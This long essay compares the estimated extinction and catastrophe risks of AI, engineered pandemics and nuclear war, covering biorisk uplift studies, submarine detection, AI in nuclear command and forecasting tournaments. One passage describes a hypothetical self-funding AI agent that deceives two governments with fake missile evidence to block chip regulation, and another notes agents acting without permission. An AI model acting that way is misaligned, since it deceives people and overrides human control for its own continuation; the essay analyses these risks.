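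Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in September to share information about AI dangers. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about whether the two countries need to go further. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because it might let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks getting them that low would take many years of slower development. An American lead of 6 to 12 months is too short for that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing.

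## AI as a cause of other dangers and a defence against them

AI may make other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, more likely, but it may also help people prevent them. Slowing AI would delay both effects. A comparison with earlier technologies has to include both and count each death only once.

### Dividing the blame

If a terrorist uses an AI model to build a virus, each death counts towards both AI and biotechnology, so adding the two totals exaggerates the harm. The public would put much of the blame on the AI company. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) predicts that courts might hold a model's creators liable for more than any single company is worth. But liability depends on who behaved badly, so it doesn't measure how much danger a technology adds.

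We can measure the danger a technology adds by asking how much the risk would fall without it. Suppose the chance of a man-made pandemic this decade is zero without modern biotechnology, 1% with biotechnology alone, and 3% with biotechnology and AI. Removing AI would lower the risk by 2 percentage points, and removing biotechnology would lower it by 3. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 5 points, more than the whole risk, because the 2 points that require both technologies are counted twice.

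The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to calculate shares that add up to the total. His method averages what each technology adds when it is counted first and when it is counted second. AI adds nothing if counted first and 2 points if counted second, so its share is 1 point. Biotechnology adds 1 point if counted first and 3 if counted second, so its share is 2. These shares would suit a chart of all the world's dangers. But someone deciding whether to restrict AI needs the 2-point figure, because that is how much safer the world would be without AI.

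The counterfactual rule can mislead when applied to one model at a time. If five companies sell models that could each have helped the terrorist, removing any one of them saves nobody, because the terrorist would use another. A company can therefore be right that its own model adds almost nothing to the risk, even if AI as a whole adds a great deal.

### Help with making a virus

Lack of skill has been a major obstacle to biological attacks, and AI could supply some of that skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 top general forecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also asked how the answer would change if AI reached certain abilities. The institute's summary,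 *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives these median answers from the experts.

| Scenario | Risk of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at fixing problems in experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% |

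If AI causes the whole difference between the first two rows, it accounts for 1.2 of the 1.5 points, or four-fifths of the risk. These epidemics could still be far smaller than a global catastrophe, which would have to kill more than 8,000 times as many people as the study's threshold requires.

The two safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. One is a law requiring companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and orders. The other requires AI companies to keep the weights of leading models private and stop users from tricking the models into giving dangerous help. But keeping weights private may only delay the risk if Chinese companies keep publishing their models. Checks on DNA orders also have to keep up with AI. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The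 team then helped develop a patch that caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched them by April 2025, only months after the experts answered. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, later put almost the same question about 2028 to 77 people, including 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). AI had already passed the virology test by then, but the median answer was again 0.3%, so the yearly risk is not necessarily 1.5% now. Perhaps the test matters less than the first group thought, or perhaps people are bad at predicting how news will change their minds. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

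The 77 also predicted the result of an experiment by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. The three main tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use. About half the novices, selected at random, could use AI models, some without their biological safeguards, while the rest had only the internet. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% (four people) and 6.6% (five people).

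The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect in either direction, but AI clearly helped less than most forecasters expected. After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without.

AI does much better when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training in biology could use language models to perform such tasks at or above expert level. But laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive for weeks, also takes practice, which a chatbot can't supply. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the evidence then available did not support popular concerns about AI and biology. There is now strong evidence that AI can supply expert knowledge, but still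 only weak evidence that it helps novices in the laboratory.

Active Site tested models from the summer of 2025, and AI agents can now operate specialised biological design software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents and such tools may create greater risks together than either does alone. Any such risk would fall under both AI and biotechnology, so adding separate totals for the two would count it twice.

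### Finding hidden missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike, a country's ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy in a first strike because they are hard to find, and Russia and China also move missiles on trucks. If AI could locate all of them, a government might believe it could win a nuclear war by attacking without warning.

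Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks cheaper engineering could make a disarming first strike possible. In some conditions a moving submarine leaves a faint wake that radar satellites can detect, and underwater drones could then follow the submarine. Tens of thousands of interceptors in space could stop any missiles that survived the attack. These systems cost too much today, but Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth.

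Judging by Pimpale's own figures, such a cut would be difficult. At two American rocket companies, research, engineering and administration make up between 49% and 69% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would still be 31% to 51% of what they are now. To reach a tenth, the cost of production would also have to fall by at least two-thirds. Pimpale expects larger savings in defence, where paperwork and security clearances raise costs. But in his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, so a tenfold saving on the interceptor would only make the two equally expensive.

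An attacker would also have to find every submarine at once. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%. To raise that to 99%, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each.

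In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez examined several new ways of detecting submarines and found that only AI analysis of sonar offered a real improvement, though a gradual one. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) points out that countries can use the same sensors and drones to protect their submarines. Winter-Levy says that the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, yet the United States did not attack.

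Fear of such a breakthrough could be dangerous even if the breakthrough never happens. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to find submarines reliably could erode a country's confidence that it can retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that loses this confidence may prepare to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack, which makes false alarms more dangerous. Horowitz (2026) argues that governments confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. Protecting submarines better might therefore reduce the danger from AI without changing any AI system.

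### What leaders hear in a crisis

Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of nuclear attack and decide what to do. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), hypersonic gliders cut this to less than ten minutes because they can steer around sensors and defences. AI helps guide these gliders, but Russia put its first one into service in 2019, so much of this change would probably have happened without recent advances in AI.

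AI can also mislead the people who advise leaders. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed a case from the war with Iran. An American military analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, adds that aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the evidence and stopped the operation.

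Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that this error could have led to human extinction. That would have required China to fight over one ship, the fighting to become nuclear, and the nuclear war to kill everyone. Even the worst nuclear wars researchers have modelled would be unlikely to kill everyone. People have made the same mistake without AI. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly reported that the Chinese ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. AI may have contributed to the 2026 error by quickly making a guess look like an ordinary, checked report.

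Similar errors would be more dangerous in a system that warns of nuclear attack. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training exercise for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains the data that sensors would produce during an attack. Engineers could design a system to check with the radar stations directly, as the officers did that day. But according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), people under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgement. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could also give leaders more information than they can handle.

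Few governments seem likely to let AI order a nuclear launch. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should keep that decision, and AI Frontiers argues that no leader would want to give it up. But a weaker nuclear power might see an advantage in letting AI decide, because an enemy that expects automatic retaliation can't hope that a frightened leader will hold back. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses how AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

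Simulations give mixed evidence about what AI would do with control of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers cites a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. But *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that simulated crises most often end in stalemate, a pause or bargaining after severe damage, and seldom in all-out war.

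An AI agent might also start a nuclear war without any access to nuclear systems. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) imagines an agent that earns money to pay for its own computing. If two nuclear powers planned to regulate the chips it ran on, it could gain by setting them against each other. It might pose as an online missile analyst, build a record of accuracy, and publish false evidence that one country was moving its warheads. Agents have already acted without permission, but Panda's scenario also requires one that can support itself and deceive two governments. The deaths in such a war would count towards both nuclear weapons and AI, since removing either would have prevented them.

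### Defences

Under the counterfactual rule, AI can also have a negative score for a danger, if there would be more of that danger without AI. AI's record in detecting outbreaks is modest so far. On 30 December 2019 HealthMap, an automated system in Boston, sent an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, but rated it only three out of five for seriousness. Human experts at the disease-reporting network ProMED published a fuller warning about half an hour later. Earlier detection would be valuable because, if cases double every five days, officials who find an outbreak ten days sooner have only a quarter as many cases to trace.

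AI can also speed up the analysis of epidemics. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that model an epidemic and write up the results in under half an hour, compared with at least 38.4 hours for a human expert. The paper warns that people could use such a system to produce convincing misinformation.

Faster design would do less for vaccines, because testing and manufacturing take most of the time. AI could help more by designing vaccines before an outbreak or predicting which ones will fail in trials. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, and a mixture of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. The same method could be dangerous if someone applied it to viruses that infect people, so the developers had left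 such viruses out of the AI's training data.

AI has made more progress in securing software. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Attackers can use such tools too. Lin suggests using AI in nuclear command to strengthen human control, for example over who has access to the weapons.

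Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could remove many other existential risks, including those from technologies not yet invented. The order in which technologies arrive would then matter. Suppose superintelligence and another new technology each bring a 5% risk of extinction, and a safe superintelligence would eliminate the other risk. The total risk is 5% if superintelligence comes first, but 9.75% if it comes second, because humanity then faces both risks.

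This is not necessarily a reason to hurry, since Bostrom accepts that more time could make superintelligence safer. It would be better for superintelligence to come second if coming first raised its risk from 5% to 20%. Some of the protection would also be dangerous. A superintelligence that could disable every nuclear arsenal would let whoever controlled it attack without fear of retaliation, which is the danger Pimpale describes.

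### When AI would lower the total risk

Suppose that existential risks other than AI total 5% over a century, and that AI would halve them to 2.5%. Let x be the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe directly, for example through misalignment. If the two risks are independent, humanity avoids both with probability (1 − x)(1 − 0.025). AI leaves the total unchanged when

1 − (1 − x)(1 − 0.025) = 0.05.

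This gives 1 − x = 0.95/0.975, so x is about 2.6%. AI makes the century safer if its own risk is below that, and more dangerous if it is above. The 2.5% should reflect both the pandemics that AI helps people start and those it prevents, so also including the former in x would count them twice.

The answer depends heavily on how much AI reduces the other risks.

| AI's effect on the other risks | Other risks with AI | Highest own risk at which AI does not raise the total |
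|---|---|---|
| Cuts them by a tenth | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Cuts them by a quarter | 3.75% | 1.3% |
| Halves them | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Cuts them by nine-tenths | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Removes them | 0% | 5% |

If AI increases the other risks even slightly, it raises the total risk, however safe AI itself is. Even if it removes them all, its own risk must stay below 5% for the total to fall. Biddle reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher who has worked at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. If he is right, AI could lower the total only if the other risks exceeded 10%.

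The calculation treats AI as a single choice, but people don't need superintelligence to detect outbreaks or find software flaws. If weaker AI cut the other risks from 5% to 4% and added a risk of 0.1%, the total would be about 4.1%. A superintelligence that halved the other risks but added a risk of 2% would bring the total to about 4.5%, which is lower than with no AI but higher than with the weaker AI.

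## What experts and forecasters estimate for each technology

Whether AI would raise or lower the total risk depends on how dangerous AI is and how dangerous everything else is. Nobody can measure either, so researchers have asked people to estimate them. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers from an early informal survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008.

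| Cause | At least a billion deaths by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 10% | 5% |
| The largest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |

Participants at a conference on global catastrophes thought nuclear war was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but AI was five times as likely to kill everyone. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause was 19%. They probably worry about such catastrophes more than most people do.

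In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 6 from all causes. He wrote that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his figure for AI is three times too high and his figure for nuclear war three times too low, AI would still be about 11 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. But these are one person's judgements, and the errors could be much larger. Other estimates that Hadshar collected include one of 0.0005% for AI over a similar period, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's.

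### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on such estimates with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group and later in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their answers. The institute gave prizes for good written explanations.

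The organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions because participants could not wait until 2100 for a prize, and nobody would be alive to receive one after an extinction. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and earned more for getting close. The organisers asked about the worst pathogens in separate surveys with no discussion, because written arguments might have given someone dangerous ideas.

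The table gives median forecasts for 2100. Catastrophes are global and above the 10% threshold, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. "Specialists" are AI experts in the AI row, nuclear experts in the nuclear war row and biology experts in the pathogens row. The last row uses the median for experts.

| Danger | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists |
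|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The specialists rated AI the most likely cause of both. But each group of specialists rated its own subject, so their column compares estimates from different people. It includes only 13 nuclear experts and, for pathogens, the seven biology experts who completed the final survey. Williams writes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that every group ranked biological risks below AI and nuclear war. However, the biology experts' estimate of 1% for extinction from engineered pathogens is higher than the nuclear experts'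 0.55% for nuclear war.

The superforecasters' order reverses because their medians imply that an AI catastrophe is more likely to end in extinction than a nuclear one. Dividing each extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives about 18% for AI and about 2% for nuclear weapons. The participants' written arguments fit this. Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that many thought a nuclear war would probably spare the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands. Some made the same argument about AI, which they thought would have little reason to hunt down remote tribes. Others replied that a capable AI system might make the whole planet uninhabitable for its own purposes.

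Even 2% may be far too high for nuclear war. The superforecasters' figure also covers smaller wars, yet it is about 185 times the higher of Luke Oman's estimates for the largest war in the soot simulations. If Oman is right, the extinction risk from AI exceeds that from nuclear war by much more than the table suggests.

The superforecasters' estimates imply similar expected deaths from AI and nuclear war. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed exactly 10% of the 8.2 billion people alive, the expected toll would be about 46 million for AI and 38 million for nuclear war. If those catastrophes killed more than about 14% on average, nuclear war would have the higher expected toll. The organisers did not ask how many people such a catastrophe would kill, so their results can't settle which toll is higher.

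Superforecasters and experts both said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing the risks. But if they were dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters would give the most to nuclear war. This suggests that they considered AI neglected rather than the greater danger overall.

### Two groups who would not budge

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers had hoped that months of argument would bring the two groups together. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since no result would prove them wrong for decades.

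The two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. A natural guess is that the superforecasters simply doubted that very capable AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked them to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts were therefore still six times as worried when both groups made the same assumption about progress. (The starting figures are lower than in the table because fewer people answered this survey.)

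Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. People's estimates for AI may therefore differ partly because some people worry more in general. Comparing one person's estimates for different dangers removes some of this effect, so the forecasts may be more useful for ranking the dangers than for judging how large each one is.

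### A separate study of nuclear war

The institute later ran a larger study of nuclear war alone. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public.

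The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with the tournament, where superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the smaller disaster must be at least as likely over the same period. The tournament covered more years, but its estimate is still higher per year, at about 0.06% compared with about 0.05% for the later one. Different people took part, so individual forecasters may not have contradicted themselves. But if one skilled panel can give the larger disaster a higher probability than another gives the smaller one, a twofold difference between AI and nuclear war means little.

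The median participant also estimated that a war between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, and that submarines becoming easier to detect would not change it. The second estimate is some evidence against the fear that AI could undermine deterrence by finding submarines, though participants may have been thinking of a gradual improvement in detection.

Williams and colleagues also list earlier surveys. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years, and 23 non-experts gave 30%. In 2005, 79 specialists in security and proliferation put the chance of a nuclear attack in the next ten years at 20%. No attack followed, which was the more likely outcome even by their estimate.

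### How the forecasts have held up

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
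|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters overestimated progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy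 considerably, which is a reason to prefer the medians to any one person's estimate.

The errors about AI suggest that the tournament's estimates of AI risk are too low, at least for the superforecasters, who raised theirs when they assumed greater progress. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the participants answered before the release of ChatGPT. On Metaculus, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. If the superforecasters' 2.13% had risen by the same factor, it would have reached about 5%, above their 4% for nuclear war. But when the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, most had not changed their minds. Alexander also thinks the main dispute was over what advanced AI would do once it existed, and test scores provide little evidence about that.

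The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate participants were therefore no more likely to share the superforecasters' low estimates than the experts' high ones.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's most recent figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists considered a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts gave these median probabilities that AI would cause a global catastrophe, as defined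 in the tournament.

| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid AI progress, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated AI's share of each expert's total. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress, so the typical expert considered AI more dangerous than all other causes combined only in the rapid case. Some of those who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. If they counted a nuclear war that AI helped to start as an AI catastrophe, the two-thirds would include part of the danger from nuclear weapons.

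The panel gave no separate figures for nuclear war or pathogens, so its estimates don't allow a direct ranking against AI. It also did not combine its estimates for rapid and slow AI progress into one. If rapid progress had a 50% chance and slow progress was the only alternative, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be 6%. With an 80% chance of rapid progress, it would be 8.4%. A full calculation would also need estimates for progress at speeds in between.

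As *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out, the institute asked experts in an earlier LEAP round what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. *Introducing LEAP* reported the result as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But experts with very different expectations could give the same answer. One who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, and so should one who thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Only the second expert sees any chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid".

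### What weakens the numbers

Who takes part affects every result. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement work on existential risk. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take such risks seriously. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whom Alexander quotes, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he met. In the later nuclear study, most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

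Small differences in how a question is asked can change the answer enormously. Readers of the tournament's full report pointed to an experiment in which members of the public estimated the chance of extinction either as a percentage or as odds, such as 1 in 1,000. Estimates given as odds were about a million times lower. People asked for a percentage may choose 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero. The effect is probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but even a far weaker effect would exceed most of the differences between estimates for different technologies.

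Estimates depend just as much on how a disaster is defined. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the same survey, such outcomes could include a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. LEAP's estimate of 1% by 2030 with rapid progress is far lower, but its threshold is more than 800 million deaths. When LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%.

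A median can also hide wide disagreement. If 51 people in a group of 100 put a risk at 0.1% and the other 49 put it at 20%, the median is 0.1% but the average is nearly 10%. Someone deciding how much to spend on safety would reach a very different answer using the average than using the median.

Very small probabilities are almost impossible to check. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 0.1% chance. If that is right, there is a 74% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance is 0.3%, there is still a 41% chance that none happens. Seeing none of the 300 events happen would therefore be less than twice as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. The institute has only 38 resolved questions, none of them about extinction. Similarly, humanity reaching 2100 without an AI-caused extinction is only about 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters'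 estimate of 0.38% as under the AI experts' 3%.

Some evidence about forecasts over decades comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023), which scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no short-term advantage. However, the nuclear specialists could learn from countries that had already acquired weapons, whereas no AI system has taken over and no engineered plague has killed a tenth of humanity, so specialists in those dangers have no past cases to study.

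### Which rankings hold across studies

Dividing one danger's estimate by another's shows how closely the studies agree on which is more likely. A ratio above 1 means the danger named first is the more likely cause.

| Estimates | AI ÷ nuclear war, extinction | AI ÷ nuclear war, global catastrophe | Engineered pathogens ÷ nuclear war, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
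| Ord, 2020 (existential catastrophe) | 100 | no estimate | 33 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Specialists, 2022 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

In all four sets of estimates, AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, or existential catastrophe in Ord's case. The estimates are not independent, because Sandberg, Bostrom and Ord all worked at the same Oxford institute, and many of the tournament's experts belonged to a movement that the three men's ideas had influenced. The superforecasters are the best check, because few of them came from that movement and they were generally sceptical about AI risk. They still thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

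Whether AI or nuclear war ranks as the more likely cause of a global catastrophe depends on who was asked and when. The Oxford participants and the superforecasters ranked nuclear war higher, while the 2022 specialists ranked AI higher. The 2026 experts would almost certainly rank AI higher if progress is rapid, since they attribute most of the total risk to it. If progress is slow, their figures imply that about 70% of the risk comes from other causes, but they don't give a separate estimate for nuclear war.

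The estimates differ most for engineered pathogens. Ord thinks they are 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters think they are only about a seventh as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The difference between existential catastrophe and extinction cannot explain much of this gap, because a nuclear war could also cause a collapse without killing everyone. The tournament's figures for pathogens may be out of date, because its participants answered before AI could match expert virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

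## Whether more technologies this dangerous will follow

The forecasts cover only dangers that people can already name. Similar forecasts made in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons and engineered viruses because nobody knew they were possible, and today's may have gaps just as large. Several writers have therefore argued that the danger comes from invention itself, whatever is invented next.

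### Earlier warnings

The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave an early version of this argument in a 1945 speech to the House of Lords, which the wiki entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes. Russell said that making war rare was not enough now that atomic weapons existed, and that the world had to abolish great wars.

The mathematician John von Neumann made the argument more general in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). He thought that human habits and reaction times largely fixed how long things took, so faster machines had mostly enlarged the area that each activity affected. For two centuries, countries and empires had coped by expanding. By the 1950s, the affected areas were reaching the size of the Earth, which left no room to expand. Von Neumann expected that by 1980 the resulting crisis would grow far beyond anything seen before, but he would not predict whether it would lead to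 war.

No nuclear war had come by 1980, and von Neumann's more specific forecasts were inaccurate. He thought energy might be free within a few decades, and he expected people to control the climate and use it as a weapon. The United States did seed clouds over Vietnam and Laos from 1967 to 1972 to flood supply routes, and a 1977 treaty banned such methods of war, but people still cannot control the climate. Von Neumann mentioned the warming effect of carbon dioxide mainly as a sign that control was possible, but the unplanned warming itself became the problem.

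Von Neumann saw little hope in bans. He argued that useful and harmful techniques were too closely linked to separate, and that a world authority strong enough to enforce a ban could exist only if countries had already settled their differences. The Montreal Protocol is evidence against him, since it phased out a group of dangerous chemicals without any such authority, but those chemicals had good substitutes. He offered no plan beyond careful daily judgement, which would take "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

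In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) compared nuclear weapons with robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, while the newer technologies would need only knowledge. Their products might also copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

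Twenty-six years later, nobody has built the self-copying robots that Joy feared. Researchers have rebuilt horsepox from mail-order DNA, which fits his warning better, but novices with AI models still mostly fail at laboratory work, so knowledge alone is not yet enough. Training a leading AI model doesn't fit his warning, because it takes vast data centres. A published model comes closer, since a small group can run it without building such facilities.

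Martin Rees was gloomier, and in his 2003 book *Our Final Century* he gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100. It is too early to judge this forecast, because if the risk is the same every year, a 50% chance of surviving 97 years implies an 85% chance of surviving the first 23. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article about their bet on a biological disaster, Rees (2021) also wrote that biomedicine had greatly improved health, and that average life expectancy had risen by seven years over 25 years. The benefits and the danger come from much the same research, as von Neumann would have expected.

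### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. But some civilisations have been destroyed by other people's inventions. He suggests that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest were like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

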